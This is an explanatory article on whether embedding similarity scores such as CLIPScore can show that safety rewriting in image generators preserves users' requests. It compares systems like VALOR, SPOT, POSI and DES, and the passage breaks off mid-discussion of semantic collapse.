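# Can embedding similarity scores verify that safety rewriting preserves what the user asked for?

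## How safety rewriting works and what similarity scores measure

Safety rewriting replaces a risky request to an AI system, or a risky answer from one, with a safer version that should keep the acceptable part of what the user wanted. It is a middle course between refusing and complying. Most published work concerns text-to-image systems such as Stable Diffusion, which turn a written description (the prompt) into a picture. Someone who asks for a picture of a bloody brawl outside a bar might get one of a heated argument there instead. Chat systems can similarly respond to a dangerous question with a harmless answer on the same subject.

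Developers of these systems usually claim that the output is safe and that it preserves the user's intent. To measure safety, they run classifiers on the output images and report the inappropriate rate, which is the share of images flagged. To measure intent, they usually report a similarity score, which measures how close two items are in a trained model's internal representation. That model is most often CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. Views differ on whether similarity scores can show that intent was preserved. One view is that they are good enough for practical use, and another is that they hide lost detail. A third is that closeness to the original request is the wrong target, because a safe version of a risky request has to differ from it.

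A harmless request is enough to show the difficulty:

> A male nurse treats a soldier in a field hospital, with no weapons in view.

A safety filter could easily flag this. VALOR, a rewriting system that Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Value-Aligned Prompt Moderation via Zero-Shot Agentic Rewriting for Safe Image Generation*, describe, has "weapon" on its list of blocked words. Suppose that a rewriter then goes to work and returns one of these:

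- Faithful paraphrase: "Inside a field hospital, a man who works as a nurse is tending a soldier, and not one weapon is visible."
- Role swap: "A soldier treats a male nurse in a field hospital, with no weapons in view."
- Lost "no": "A male nurse treats a soldier in a field hospital, with weapons in view."
- Changed gender: "A female nurse treats a soldier in a field hospital, with no weapons in view."

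Only the paraphrase gives the user what they asked for, yet it shares the fewest words with the original. The role swap uses the same words in a different order, and the other two versions each differ from the original by a single word. A measure that counted shared words would therefore rank all three failures above the paraphrase. Embeddings are meant to improve on word counts, and the question is by how much.

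### Where a system can intervene

The most direct method is to rewrite the prompt and leave the image generator alone. Image systems already rewrite prompts to get better pictures. *Boogu-Image-0.1* (2026) describes this kind of rewriter as a translator of intent and states that no rewriter should do worse than leaving the prompt as it was. Safety rewriters have not always met that standard. In *SPOT*, Lee, Yoon and Kang (2026) ran four of them on 3,000 harmless captions from COCO, a standard collection of captioned photographs, and counted how many captions each left unchanged. The share was 97.7% for their own system, SPOT, 92.4% for VALOR, 54.9% for Iterative Prompt Refinement, and only 25.9% for POSI, an earlier system built on a fine-tuned language model.

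How much of a prompt a safety rewriter should keep depends on its instructions. *Personalized Safety Alignment for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) has a language model replace the harmful object or action with a neutral one while "preserving the original scene's layout and style". The instruction in *AlignGuard* (2024) is to write a very positive statement that "can be opposed to the given sentences", so a rewrite that reverses the request counts as good. Both papers use the rewrites to make training pairs of unsafe and safe prompts.

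Other methods leave the prompt unchanged and steer the image as it is generated. Most current image generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in steps. At each step, the model estimates the noise twice, once with the prompt and once without. The system then exaggerates the difference between the two estimates, which pulls the image toward the prompt. *Safe Latent Diffusion* (2022) added a term that pushes the image away from an unsafe concept described in words. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) argues that a direction derived from a broad notion of "unsafe" mixes many things together, so steering strong enough to remove the harm also suppresses harmless features.

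Newer steering methods try to be more selective. *SP-Guard* (Yu and Moon, 2025) estimates how harmful the prompt is and steers only the unsafe regions of the image. *Test-Time Scaling for Safe Text-Guided Image Generation via Intermediate Clean Estimates* (Sakurai, Yan and Xu, 2026) checks the partly generated image instead of the prompt. At every step, the method takes the diffusion model's rough estimate of the finished image and compares it with a library of forbidden concepts. If the similarity to any of them passes a threshold (0.19 by default), the method adjusts the prompt's embedding and restarts from the same noise. It leaves images that never cross the threshold unchanged.

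The remaining option is to retrain part of the model. Some methods retrain the component that removes the noise. Others retrain the text encoder, the component that turns the prompt into numbers before any drawing starts. Hu, Jiang and Gong (2025), in *SafeText*, do this with 30,000 safe and 30,000 unsafe prompts. Training minimizes

L_u − λ L_e

where L_u is the average distance between the old and new encodings of safe prompts, L_e is the same average for unsafe prompts, and λ sets the balance between them. Safe prompts stay where they were and unsafe prompts move a long way. Nothing in the formula fixes where an unsafe prompt should land, so nothing in it protects the acceptable part of a mixed request. Related methods do set a destination, by pulling each unsafe prompt toward the encoding of a safe counterpart, as Yousaf, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of High Utility in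 Safety Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, describe.

### One prompt on its way through VALOR

VALOR is a useful example because it links most of the steps that rewriters use. Zhao and colleagues discuss the prompt "naked running is forbidden". Without rewriting, an image generator may well respond to this prompt with naked runners, because these models handle prohibition badly.

VALOR first runs three checks on the prompt and flags it if any one of them is triggered. The word check looks for any of more than 150 listed terms, such as "naked". The meaning check turns the prompt into an embedding and compares it with a set of unsafe reference phrases. It is triggered if the highest cosine similarity exceeds 0.32. The value check looks for acts and places that are offensive only in combination, such as pole dancing in a congress. It is triggered only when the prompt is close to both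 the list of acts and the list of places.

VALOR then checks the prompt's intent. A grammatical parser identifies "forbidden" as the root of the sentence and "running" as its subject. Because a word of prohibition governs an unsafe visual idea, VALOR classifies the prompt as "intention" rather than ordinary unsafe content. The category determines which instructions a language model receives along with the request to rewrite. For this prompt, a sensible result would be something like a prohibition sign, which conveys the message without the nudity.

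The new prompt replaces the old one only if it passes another safety check. The model then generates the image, and an image classifier inspects it. If the classifier flags the image, VALOR appends a phrase specifying "artistic illustration style, with safe and respectful composition" and generates the image again.

The published pseudocode tests for safety before and after the image is drawn, but it has no step that compares the new prompt with the old one to check that the meaning is preserved. The method relies on its instructions to the language model to preserve meaning, and the evidence that this works comes from average scores calculated afterwards over test sets.

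### Embeddings, CLIP and the cosine

An embedding is a list of numbers by which a model represents a text or an image. Training arranges these lists so that related items lie close together, and the usual measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the results. The bottom divides out their lengths as vectors, so the score depends only on their directions. A cosine of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction, and 0 means they are at a right angle.

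The training determines what "related" means. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. CLIP has one encoder for images and one for texts, and both map their inputs to the same space. In each round of training, the encoders receive N matching pairs. Contrastive training raises the cosine similarity of these N pairs and lowers that of the N² − N mismatched ones. Radford and colleagues used a batch size N of 32,768, which gives more than a billion mismatched pairs per round.

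They chose this scheme because it let the model learn more efficiently. They first trained a model to predict the exact words of each caption, and it learned slowly. Predicting only which text as a whole belongs to which image was easier, and it made learning about four times as efficient as predicting even an unordered set of the caption's words.

To do well on the easier task, CLIP's encoders must pick the right caption for a picture out of 32,768 candidates from all over the web. Hardly any of the other captions will involve a nurse and a soldier, and almost none will describe the same scene with the roles reversed or the weapons put back in. Matching the subject matter is therefore nearly always enough to pick the right caption. This argument is based on the training objective, not on a measurement of what CLIP learned, and an encoder may learn more than its objective requires. But it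 is a reason to check whether CLIP misses changes like reversed roles or restored weapons when it is used to judge meaning.

CLIP's text encoder also has a length limit, which Radford and colleagues set at 76 tokens (words or pieces of words). To handle longer texts, *SSP* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2024) cuts them into equal segments and averages the results. If a "no" and the thing it negates fall in different segments, they would be encoded separately.

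CLIPScore is the most common way of turning all this into a reported number. Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, designed it to grade captions for photographs, and they tested it by how well it agreed with human ratings of captions. For a text embedding c and an image embedding v,

CLIPScore(c, v) = 2.5 × max(cos(c, v), 0)

The multiplier only rescales the scores. Hessel and colleagues never saw a negative cosine between an image and a caption, and the values they saw ranged from about 0 to about 0.4, so multiplying by 2.5 stretches them over the range from 0 to 1. They score a whole collection by averaging the scores of all its pairs.

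Papers use the name "CLIP score" for different scalings. Zhao and colleagues multiply the cosine by 100, so a cosine of 0.28 is 28 on their scale but 0.70 on the original one. Cosines between two texts are also not comparable with cosines between a text and an image, even when the same model produces both, so readers can't apply the same standard of "high similarity" to each. Cheng and colleagues report an average cosine of 0.94 between original and rewritten prompts, which is an angle of about 20 degrees. A cosine of 0.4, or about 66 degrees, is near the top of what Hessel and colleagues saw between images and captions.

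Papers on safety rewriting also use BLIP scores and sentence embeddings. BLIP, like CLIP, is a model that links images with text, and its scores serve the same purpose. *Iterative Prompt Refinement for Safer Text-to-Image Generation* (Jeon, Oh and colleagues, 2025) uses BLIP to grade how well its images match the prompts, perhaps because its system trains against CLIP and a second model is a more independent check. Sentence embeddings come from models that handle only text. Lee and colleagues use a small text model, MiniLM, to measure the distance between an original prompt and its rewrite.

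### Four comparisons that go by the name of preservation

A rewriting system involves the original prompt, the rewritten prompt, the picture the original would have produced and the picture the user gets. Papers that report "preservation" or "alignment" may compare any of several pairs of these, and each comparison measures something different.

Comparing the original and rewritten text takes less computation than the other checks because it doesn't require an image. Cheng and colleagues call this comparison prompt consistency and compute it as the cosine similarity between CLIP embeddings. Lee and colleagues use it to choose a rewrite. In their method, SPOT, a language model proposes several candidates, and the one selected has the lowest sum of the angle between its embedding and the original's and a penalty for estimated risk above a set limit. This comparison can detect a rewrite that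 changes the subject, but it can detect a role swap or a lost "no" only if the embedding captures enough of the sentence's structure. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their distance measure helps limit drift but doesn't guarantee that the meaning is preserved.

Text similarity also compares only the text, and the generator may do something unexpected with a text that looks fine. Cheng and colleagues keep the user's words and append the name of a camera to make the picture look more like a photograph, so text similarity is very high. But they found that GPT-4, their image generator, sometimes treated a mention of camera shooting as a request to draw a camera.

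Comparing the original text with the new image covers every step from what the user typed to what the user sees, so of the four comparisons it comes closest to the question users care about. Hao, Chi and colleagues (2022), in *Optimizing Prompts for Text-to-Image Generation*, insist on this comparison because it keeps the score tied to what the user wanted, though their system rewrites prompts for beauty, not safety. Jeon and colleagues use it in training, where the reward for a rewrite combines a safety score for the new image with the CLIP cosine between that image and the original prompt.

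Comparing the original prompt with the new picture still has two weaknesses. First, a low score may result from the image generator rather than the rewrite, since the original prompt might have scored no higher. Hao and colleagues found that unmodified user prompts averaged only 0.28 against their own pictures, and they judged about 0.26 to be relevant enough. Second, when the request is unsafe, the original prompt names what the new picture must leave out, so a successful rewrite lowers the score.

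Comparing the rewritten prompt with the new image is a much weaker test, because it measures only whether the generator followed the rewritten prompt. If the rewriter changes the male nurse to a woman and the generator draws a woman, the prompt and image match. All four rewrites of the nurse prompt could score well on this comparison, so a high score is no evidence that the rewrite preserved the user's request.

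Papers don't always make clear whether they compared the image with the original prompt or the rewritten one. Zhao and colleagues define their CLIP score as the match between an image and its "corresponding" text description, which could mean either version. On a set of prompts that tend to produce sexual images, their score rises from 26.70 with no safety system to 27.69 with VALOR. If they used the original prompts, removing unsafe content made the images fit the unsafe requests better, which would be surprising. If they used the rewritten prompts, the rise shows only that those prompts are easy for the image model to depict. Their discussion cites the 27.69 as evidence that VALOR preserves harmless images, but in their table that figure is for the sexual prompts. The figure for harmless COCO captions is 24.65, the same as for the unmodified model.

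The last pair is the pictures a model draws before and after retraining. Hu and colleagues give the model the same safe prompt and random seed both times, then compare the results with LPIPS, which uses an image-recognition network to measure visual difference. Zero means no difference. The seed has to be the same because a diffusion model will draw two quite different pictures from one prompt if the starting noise differs. They also report FID, which compares the overall statistics of two large sets of images and so cannot score an individual picture.

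Comparing pictures works well for checking whether a safety measure disturbed requests that it should have left alone, but the results are much harder to interpret for rewritten requests. Zhao and colleagues use the picture from the unmodified prompt as the standard and mostly get LPIPS values between 0.7 and 0.95, which indicates very different pictures on a scale that they describe as running from 0 to 1. A difference that large could mean that the meaning changed, but it could equally come from details such as where a nurse stands or the color of a tent. When the original picture was unsafe, the new one isn't meant to look like it.

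The choice of pair depends partly on the intervention. Steering and retraining produce no second text, so the new picture can be compared only with the original prompt or the old picture. The choice of test prompts matters just as much. Of the twelve safety methods that Yousaf and colleagues tabulate, eleven have reported CLIPScores, nine of them measured on COCO captions, which are harmless. A good score on these captions shows that the system leaves ordinary requests alone, which is useful, but it doesn't show what happens to requests that the system does rewrite.

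### Verifying one rewrite and ranking many systems

Verifying an individual rewrite means deciding whether it kept what the user asked for. This yes-or-no decision can be wrong in two ways. A false acceptance passes a rewrite that changed the request, while a false rejection discards a faithful one. A false rejection is easier to recover from, because the system can try again or ask the user. After a false acceptance, a user who asked for no weapons, for example, could get a picture full of them and be told that the rewrite preserved their intent.

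A similarity gate accepts a rewrite if its score exceeds a fixed threshold τ and rejects it otherwise. Raising τ reduces false acceptances but increases false rejections. The less the scores of faithful and unfaithful rewrites overlap, the lower both error rates can be. If the scores overlap heavily, no value of τ keeps both rates low.

Ranking systems is easier than verifying individual rewrites. To compare two systems, researchers average each system's scores over hundreds or thousands of prompts. Jeon and colleagues, for example, report an average BLIP score of 0.2329 for one round of their refinement and 0.2301 for POSI. Averaging reduces the noise in individual scores, so even a crude measure may rank systems correctly. But it can also hide the failures that verification is meant to catch. Suppose, hypothetically, that a system reverses the meaning of one request in twenty and that each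 reversal lowers cosine similarity by 0.02. The system's average then falls by 0.001, a difference that usually disappears when a paper rounds to two decimals.

The VALOR and SPOT papers report error rates for individual safety decisions, but only averages for preservation. Zhao and colleagues give false positive and false negative rates for VALOR's detection of unsafe prompts, and the false negative rate reaches 33.3% with the smallest of their language models. SPOT accepts or rejects each finished image according to a risk score. Lee and colleagues report that 96.4% of prompts yield an accepted image within the allowed number of attempts, and that the system returns its last attempt anyway for the other 3.6%.

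A similarity check for the nurse and soldier example would need a threshold below the paraphrase's score and above the scores of the role swap, the lost "no" and the changed gender. If any of those three scores higher than the paraphrase, no such threshold exists.

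## The view that similarity scores are good enough

The practical case for similarity scores is that they help developers make the many small decisions involved in building a safety rewriter, such as whether last week's change to the instructions made the pictures worse or whether a larger language model is worth its cost. For these decisions, a number that is easy to compute and usually rises when the system improves is enough, even without proof that every rewrite kept its meaning. Developers seldom make this argument outright, but they imply it when they train their systems against the scores and report those scores as evidence that the user's intent survived.

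### Cost and repeatability

Embedding scores are fast. In *Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics* (2026), CLIPScore took 5.4 minutes to score 1,800 pairs of images and texts, or about 0.18 seconds per pair. GPT-5, rating each image against its text, took 329 minutes, or about 11 seconds per pair.

That gap matters most in training. One pass of reinforcement learning for POSI, a rewriter from 2024, involves ten images for each of 842 prompts. At the speeds above, CLIP would score those 8,420 images in about 25 minutes, while GPT-5 would need more than a day.

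CLIPScore's speed advantage over other alternatives is much smaller, and it is shrinking. VQAScore is the probability that a model that handles both images and text answers "yes" when asked whether the picture shows what the text describes. In the same timings it took 10.2 minutes, only about twice as long as CLIPScore. *DEPICT* (2026) reports about 0.10 seconds per pair for VQAScore on a single high-end NVIDIA chip, and 0.36 seconds for Soft-TIFA, which uses several separate questions about the prompt. Even Soft-TIFA would therefore take only 18 minutes to check 3,000 pictures. Speed is still a reason to use CLIP inside a training loop, but no longer much of a reason to use it for the final evaluation.

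Repeatability is a better argument for similarity scores. A fixed, public encoder gives the same picture and text the same score every time, and other researchers can run it. But a company can change or withdraw a commercial model used as a judge. *Critic-Guided Reinforcement Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion* (2026) applies similarity scoring properly by naming the exact CLIP encoder, averaging over 30,000 prompts and computing how much the result varies between random seeds.

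But the scores aren't always comparable between papers. On COCO captions, the unmodified image model averages 24.65 in the VALOR paper and 33.42 in the SPOT paper.

### Visible damage lowers the score

Similarity scores also drop when something goes badly wrong. *SafeDiffusion-R1* (Kumar, Deria and colleagues, 2026) compared versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4 retrained with various methods to stop drawing nudity. The unmodified model had an average CLIP cosine of 0.313, and four of the retrained models scored between 0.303 and 0.312. Three scored lower: SalUn at 0.282, Scissorhands at 0.223 and EraseDiff at 0.179.

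The same three models scored badly on FID, which compares whole sets of images. Their scores were 71, 173 and 308, compared with 37 for the unmodified model, where higher is worse. Kumar and colleagues also looked at the images and describe those from EraseDiff and Scissorhands as often distorted. A developer with only the CLIP scores would therefore have rejected the right models.

The scores can also show gradual losses. When Jeon and colleagues allowed their system, Iterative Prompt Refinement (IPR), three rounds of rewriting instead of one, the inappropriate rate fell from 0.18 to 0.13 and the BLIP score fell from 0.2329 to 0.2122. A developer can use figures like these to decide when another round would lose too much.

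Smaller errors are a harder test, and the type of error matters. Hessel and colleagues used 32,000 images to check whether CLIPScore rates a true caption higher than a copy with one noun phrase swapped, such as "bicycle" for "motorcycle". A swapped noun changes the subject matter, which CLIP is trained to match. None of the three failures in the nurse and soldier example changes a noun, so success on this test would be little evidence that similarity scores can detect them.

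### How POSI trains a rewriter

POSI, the prompt rewriter introduced in *Universal Prompt Optimizer for Safe Text-to-Image Generation*, shows how similarity scores entered safety rewriting. Wu, Gao and colleagues (2024) designed it to work with any image generator, including commercial ones whose internals they could not access. They tested it on 20 prompts that both DALL-E 3 and Midjourney had refused. After rewriting, DALL-E 3 generated images for 18 of them and Midjourney for 19. This benefits users who would otherwise get no image, even if the result doesn't perfectly match their request.

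Wu and colleagues built POSI in three steps, starting with collecting pairs of toxic and clean prompts. They wrote a few pairs by hand and gave them to GPT-3.5 Turbo as examples, with instructions to change only the harmful words. GPT-3.5 Turbo then rewrote prompts from I2P, a public collection of prompts that tend to produce inappropriate images. It rejected some of the 3,561 prompts, which left 3,390 pairs.

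Some of the example rewrites change the prompt much more than others. One turns "a bad apple on the white table" into "a normal apple on the white table", which changes only one word. Another turns a "night of despair" into an "evening of happiness", which reverses the mood of the picture.

In the second step, Wu and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA, a language model with 7 billion parameters, to produce the clean prompt when given the toxic one. This taught the model to rewrite but did not make it very safe. On 300 test prompts from I2P, the inappropriate rate fell from 0.49 to 0.38.

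The third step was reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out rewrites and learns from a reward. For each training prompt x, it writes a new prompt x′, and Stable Diffusion 1.4 draws ten images from x′. The reward is

R = average of [5 − 5q(i)] + average of [min(0.31, cos(x′, i))] − β log[π(x′ | x) / π₀(x′ | x)]

where both averages run over the ten images i. In the first term, q(i) is the confidence of a safety classifier, Q16, that the image is inappropriate. The second term is the CLIP similarity, which earns nothing extra above 0.31. The third penalizes the model π for moving away from π₀, the fine-tuned model from the second step, so that it doesn't learn to write nonsense that happens to score well.

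Wu and colleagues' system relies on CLIP similarity, but they cap the reward for it for a practical reason. Unmodified Stable Diffusion averages a similarity of about 0.3 on I2P prompts. When they let the model earn more reward for higher similarity, it became worse at removing unsafe content and training became very unstable.

The CLIP term compares the image with the rewritten prompt, not the original, so a rewrite that drops half the request can still get the full CLIP reward. Wu and colleagues explain that rewrites stay close to the originals early in training, so this comparison makes training steadier and still helps to protect the acceptable part of the request. That argument gets weaker as training goes on and the rewrites can move further from the originals.

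The CLIP term is also small, contributing at most 0.31 to the reward, while the safety term can contribute up to 5. On the test prompts, POSI lowered Q16's average confidence from 0.40 to 0.22, which raises the reward by about 0.92, three times what the CLIP term would add for the best possible match. The GPT-3.5 pairs and the penalty for diverging from the fine-tuned model probably did more than the similarity score to keep POSI's rewrites close to the originals. Wu and colleagues did not test a version without the CLIP term, so its contribution is unknown.

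### What POSI achieved

With all three steps, the inappropriate rate on the I2P test prompts fell from 0.49 to 0.24. Wu and colleagues had used Q16 both to train the system and to grade it, so they repeated the test with a different classifier. The rate again fell by about half, from 0.25 to 0.13.

To test whether the rewrites preserved intent, the researchers switched from CLIP to BLIP and compared the images with the original prompts instead.

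Combining POSI with methods that steer image generation lowered the BLIP score by an average of 12%. The paper calls this drop marginal, and its abstract reports "no significant impact on text alignment". Combining POSI with a retrained model raised the score slightly. The paper suggests that retraining had damaged the model's ability to follow prompts and that rewriting made up for some of the damage.

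Whether a 12% loss is marginal depends on its cause. Some of the loss comes from removing unsafe content. The rest could come from rewrites that are all slightly less faithful to their prompts, or from some that drop the user's request entirely.

The examples in the paper's appendix suggest that POSI sometimes keeps the main parts of a request and sometimes loses them. It changes a grizzly bear with a mounted minigun into a "gentle bear holding a mounted toy", which keeps the animal and the joke. It changes an armed robbery seen from the perspective of a shop's cat into a person having a friendly interaction with the cat, so the cat goes from observer to participant. A third prompt describes a wine bottle and a skull on a table, with the skull made of smoke coming out of the bottle. POSI's version, "Beautiful wine bottle with a unique design, inspired by a fairytale", omits the skull, the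 smoke, the table and the painter whose style the user had named.

These are examples that Wu and colleagues chose to illustrate their method, so they are unlikely to be its worst results.

### Similarity in newer training rewards

Later systems give similarity a larger role. *Safe Image Generation via Reinforcement Learning* (Han and Lee, 2026) leaves the prompt and image model unchanged and trains a small controller that decides how strongly to steer each image away from unsafe content. The controller is rewarded during generation for reducing signs of unsafe content. Its final reward combines a visual appeal score, a penalty for any remaining unsafe content and the image's CLIP similarity to the original prompt.

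Without the final reward, which is based on the finished image, the system was nearly as safe, with an inappropriate rate of 0.22 instead of 0.19. But its CLIP score fell from 0.31 to 0.27, and its FID worsened from 15.76 to 18.43. So a system that learns only to avoid harm drifts from the user's request, and the final reward helps limit this.

It is less clear how much of this difference is due to CLIP. Han and Lee removed all three parts of the final reward at once, so the score for visual appeal may account for some of it. The CLIP score is also weak evidence, because the full system was trained to raise it. The FID result is more convincing because FID was not part of the reward.

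Kumar and colleagues offer stronger evidence that training on similarity can improve something other than similarity. They trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 with a reward based on HPSv2, a version of CLIP tuned to human preferences. For unsafe prompts, they first shifted the prompt's embedding toward a safe direction so that drawing the unsafe part would not increase the reward. The rate of inappropriate images fell from 48.9% to 18.07%.

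Kumar and colleagues then tested the model on GenEval, a benchmark of prompts about the number, position and color of objects. Accuracy rose from 42.08% to 47.83%. Much of this gain came from training on more than 7,100 prompts in GenEval's style. When they trained only on prompts about nudity, accuracy rose only to 44.12%. The improvement was also uneven. Accuracy on prompts with two objects rose from 39.65% to 61.36%, while accuracy on counting fell from 31.56% to 30.00%.

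The same paper also shows how careless use of the score can make a model worse. In one variant, Kumar and colleagues trained only on unsafe prompts and multiplied the CLIP score by −1, so the model got a higher reward the less its picture resembled the request. Unsafe content almost disappeared, but FID rose from 91 to 167 and the average CLIP score fell from 27.07 to 23.31, because the model had learned only what to avoid, not what to draw instead.

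### SPOT's test on harmless captions

The best support for the practical view comes from the comparison by Lee and colleagues on 3,000 harmless COCO captions. None of these captions needs rewriting, so any change is at best unnecessary. The share of captions that each system left alone therefore provides a check on the similarity score that doesn't depend on embeddings.

The table gives the results for four rewriters with Stable Diffusion 1.5. The last column is calculated from the others by dividing the fall in mean CLIPScore by the share of captions that the rewriter changed. This assumes that unchanged captions lose nothing on average.

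| System | Captions left unchanged | CLIPScore | FID (lower is better) | Implied loss per changed caption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | All | 33.42 | 32.34 | None |
| SPOT | 97.7% | 33.36 | 32.46 | 2.6 |
| VALOR | 92.4% | 33.28 | 32.61 | 1.8 |
| IPR | 54.9% | 30.10 | 37.78 | 7.4 |
| POSI | 25.9% | 28.49 | 34.26 | 6.7 |

Systems that left more captions alone had higher CLIPScores. The score also revealed a defect in POSI, which rewrote about three quarters of the harmless captions. This is probably because every pair in its training data started with a toxic prompt, so POSI had no examples of prompts it should leave unchanged. Wu and colleagues tested it only on prompts chosen to cause trouble, so their tests could not show this defect.

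The pattern also held when Lee and colleagues repeated the test across image models. SPOT's score stayed within 0.06 of the unmodified model's on Stable Diffusion 1.5, Stable Diffusion 2.1 and SDXL, a larger model. IPR lost 3.32, 3.14 and 2.18 points on the same three. A developer using these scores to choose between SPOT and IPR for ordinary requests would pick SPOT on all three models.

### How much the agreement proves

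Four systems can be ordered in only 24 ways, so two unrelated measures would rank them identically about once in 24 tries. The order of the top two is also uncertain. SPOT beats VALOR by only 0.08 points, and Lee and colleagues report no error bars because repeating all the runs would have cost too much.

One side experiment gives a rough idea of the uncertainty. In SPOT's safety checks, a model chooses between A for safe and B for unsafe. Swapping the two letters should make no difference, but it moved SPOT's CLIPScore from 33.36 to 33.25, a bigger change than the gap between SPOT and VALOR. The CLIPScores support only a division into two groups, with SPOT and VALOR well ahead of IPR and POSI.

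FID separates the systems into the same two groups but orders the second group differently. POSI scores 34.26, clearly better than IPR's 37.78, even though POSI changed far more captions. Both measures could be right, since they capture different things, but a developer choosing between POSI and IPR would pick a different system depending on which measure they used.

Comparing the text before and after rewriting shows exactly how many captions a system changed, without embeddings. A similarity score is therefore useful only if it also indicates how bad the changes were. The last column of the table suggests that it does for IPR and POSI. Their loss of about 7 points per changed caption is large, and it means that many of their rewrites did more than rephrase.

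The same calculation is almost uninformative for SPOT. SPOT changed only 69 of the 3,000 captions (2.3%), so a small error in the overall mean becomes a large error in the loss per changed caption. If SPOT's true mean were lower by 0.11, the amount that swapping the letters moved it, the implied loss per changed caption would rise from 2.6 to 7.4 points, the same as IPR's. The averages are therefore compatible with SPOT rewriting much more faithfully than IPR, or just much less often.

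SPOT's result also shows how far a mean can dilute rare damage. Suppose that each of the captions that SPOT changed had lost 10 points. The mean would have fallen by

0.023 × 10 = 0.23

or from 33.42 to 33.19. A loss of 10 points is severe. In the comparison by Kumar and colleagues, EraseDiff lost about 13 points on the same scale, and its pictures were often visibly distorted. Yet a system that did nearly that much damage to 69 users' requests would still score within 1% of the unmodified model, and most readers would take its result as a success.

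An average similarity score can miss outright refusals because it covers only the pictures that were generated. GuardT2I, a filter that Lee and colleagues also tested, refused 32.87% of the harmless captions, but its score hardly moved, at 33.20. Lee and colleagues point this out and advise reading such scores together with the refusal rate.

Defenders of similarity scores could reasonably answer much of this by proposing that developers count refusals separately, average the scores over changed prompts only, or report the lowest scores along with the mean. These steps are easy, and together they would remove most of the dilution. But they would help only if a rewrite that damages the request scores lower than one that doesn't. A picture as distorted as EraseDiff's does score lower. However, a rewrite that brings the weapons back into the field hospital would still produce a good picture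 of a nurse, a soldier and a tent, and its score might not fall at all.

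## The view that similarity scores hide lost detail

A model can draw attractive pictures of the right subject and still get the details wrong. Skeptics argue that this has already happened to image models retrained for safety, and that the usual scores did not reflect it. Yousaf and colleagues, who made the fullest case for this in July 2026, call the result an "illusion of high utility", where utility means how well a model still serves harmless requests.

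The main example for this view is DES, a method that retrains only the text encoder. DES moves the embeddings of unsafe prompts toward safe ones, pulls the embedding of "nudity" toward a neutral one, and tries to leave the embeddings of safe prompts unchanged. Ahn and Jung (2025), in *Mitigating Sexual Content Generation via Embedding Distortion in Text-conditioned Diffusion Models*, report that attacks on Stable Diffusion 1.5 succeed only 0.52% of the time with DES, while FID and CLIP score remain comparable to the original model's. These figures suggest that DES makes the model safer with almost no loss for ordinary users.

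### Testing the same models with questions

Most other methods are supported by similar evidence. Ten of the twelve that Yousaf and colleagues list reported both FID and CLIPScore, and only Safe Latent Diffusion added a study with human judges. *Detect-and-Guide* (2025), which is not on the list, used VQAScore, but only to grade images generated from unsafe prompts. Evaluation practices have been slow to change. *Disciplined Diffusion* (2026) reports CLIP scores and LPIPS, and *Concept Acupuncturist* (2026), published three months after the critique, still uses FID to measure image quality.

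Yousaf and colleagues tested eight existing methods and their own, SAGE, on TIFA, in which a model answers questions about each image. Each system generated one image for each of 4,081 harmless prompts, and the TIFA score is the share of 25,829 questions answered correctly. They calculated CLIPScore and FID on different images, generated from 10,000 COCO captions. Their CLIPScore is the cosine similarity multiplied by 100.

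| Model | Part changed | TIFA | CLIPScore | FID (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | None | 76.3 | 26.5 | 17.23 |
| SAGE | Text encoder | 75.4 | 26.4 | 15.93 |
| RECE | Image network | 74.8 | 26.0 | 17.51 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion | Steering only | 73.9 | 25.5 | 21.85 |
| DES | Text encoder | 71.6 | 25.5 | 16.23 |
| STEREO | Image network | 69.9 | 24.6 | 21.69 |
| AdvUnlearn | Text encoder | 63.1 | 23.9 | 20.67 |
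| MACE | Image network | 62.6 | 23.8 | 24.87 |
| SaFeR-CLIP | Text encoder | 60.7 | 22.4 | 32.31 |
| Safe-CLIP | Text encoder | 60.1 | 22.3 | 33.40 |

With DES, FID improved and CLIPScore fell by one point, but TIFA fell from 76.3 to 71.6, a relative loss of 6.2%. Some other methods had much larger losses, including 20.4% for SaFeR-CLIP, an earlier method by several of the same researchers.

DES's score fell most on questions about food, from 84.1 to 71.1. The paper calls this a 13.0% drop, but it is 13.0 percentage points, or about 15.5% in relative terms. The next largest drop was 9.1 points, on questions about materials.

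The paper's abstract describes the damage as failures in "object counts, attributes, and relationships". That description fits some of the other methods better than it fits DES. DES lost 4.3 points on counting, 2.2 on attributes and 1.2 on spatial relations, while AdvUnlearn lost 19.1 on counting. So DES mostly got worse at drawing certain kinds of objects, while AdvUnlearn also lost much of its ability to draw the right number of objects.

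The loss was larger for long prompts. Yousaf and colleagues took 100 harmless prompts averaging 66 words and had GPT-4o grade the pictures. The unmodified model scored 56.1 and DES scored 44.5, about a fifth lower. The sample is small and the judge is different, but the result suggests that users who specify more detail lose more of what they asked for.

### Semantic collapse

Yousaf and colleagues trace the damage to the way that DES and similar methods protect safe prompts. In training, these methods minimize

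L_util = 1 − average of cos(T(p), T₀(p))

where T₀(p) is the original encoder's embedding of a safe prompt p, and T(p) is the new encoder's. This is a similarity score used as a training target, and it treats each prompt separately. Suppose, hypothetically, that two prompts start with a cosine of 0.95, which puts them about 18 degrees apart. If each moves 9 degrees toward the other, each still has a cosine of 0.99 with its old position. But the two prompts now have the same embedding.

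The paper's name for this kind of damage is semantic collapse, and it has two parts: the embeddings contract, and prompts change neighbors. To measure contraction, Yousaf and colleagues take B safe prompts, scale each embedding z(i) to length 1, and calculate the spread around the mean embedding z̄:

S = (1/B) Σ ‖z(i) − z̄‖²

For vectors of length 1, the spread S equals 1 minus the average cosine over all pairs (counting each prompt paired with itself), so it shrinks exactly when the prompts become more alike on average. The spread ratio, S after retraining divided by S before, is 0.80 for DES and about 0.71 for AdvUnlearn.

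To measure changes of neighbor, they list the K prompts closest to each prompt before and after retraining, and divide the number of prompts on both lists by the number on either:

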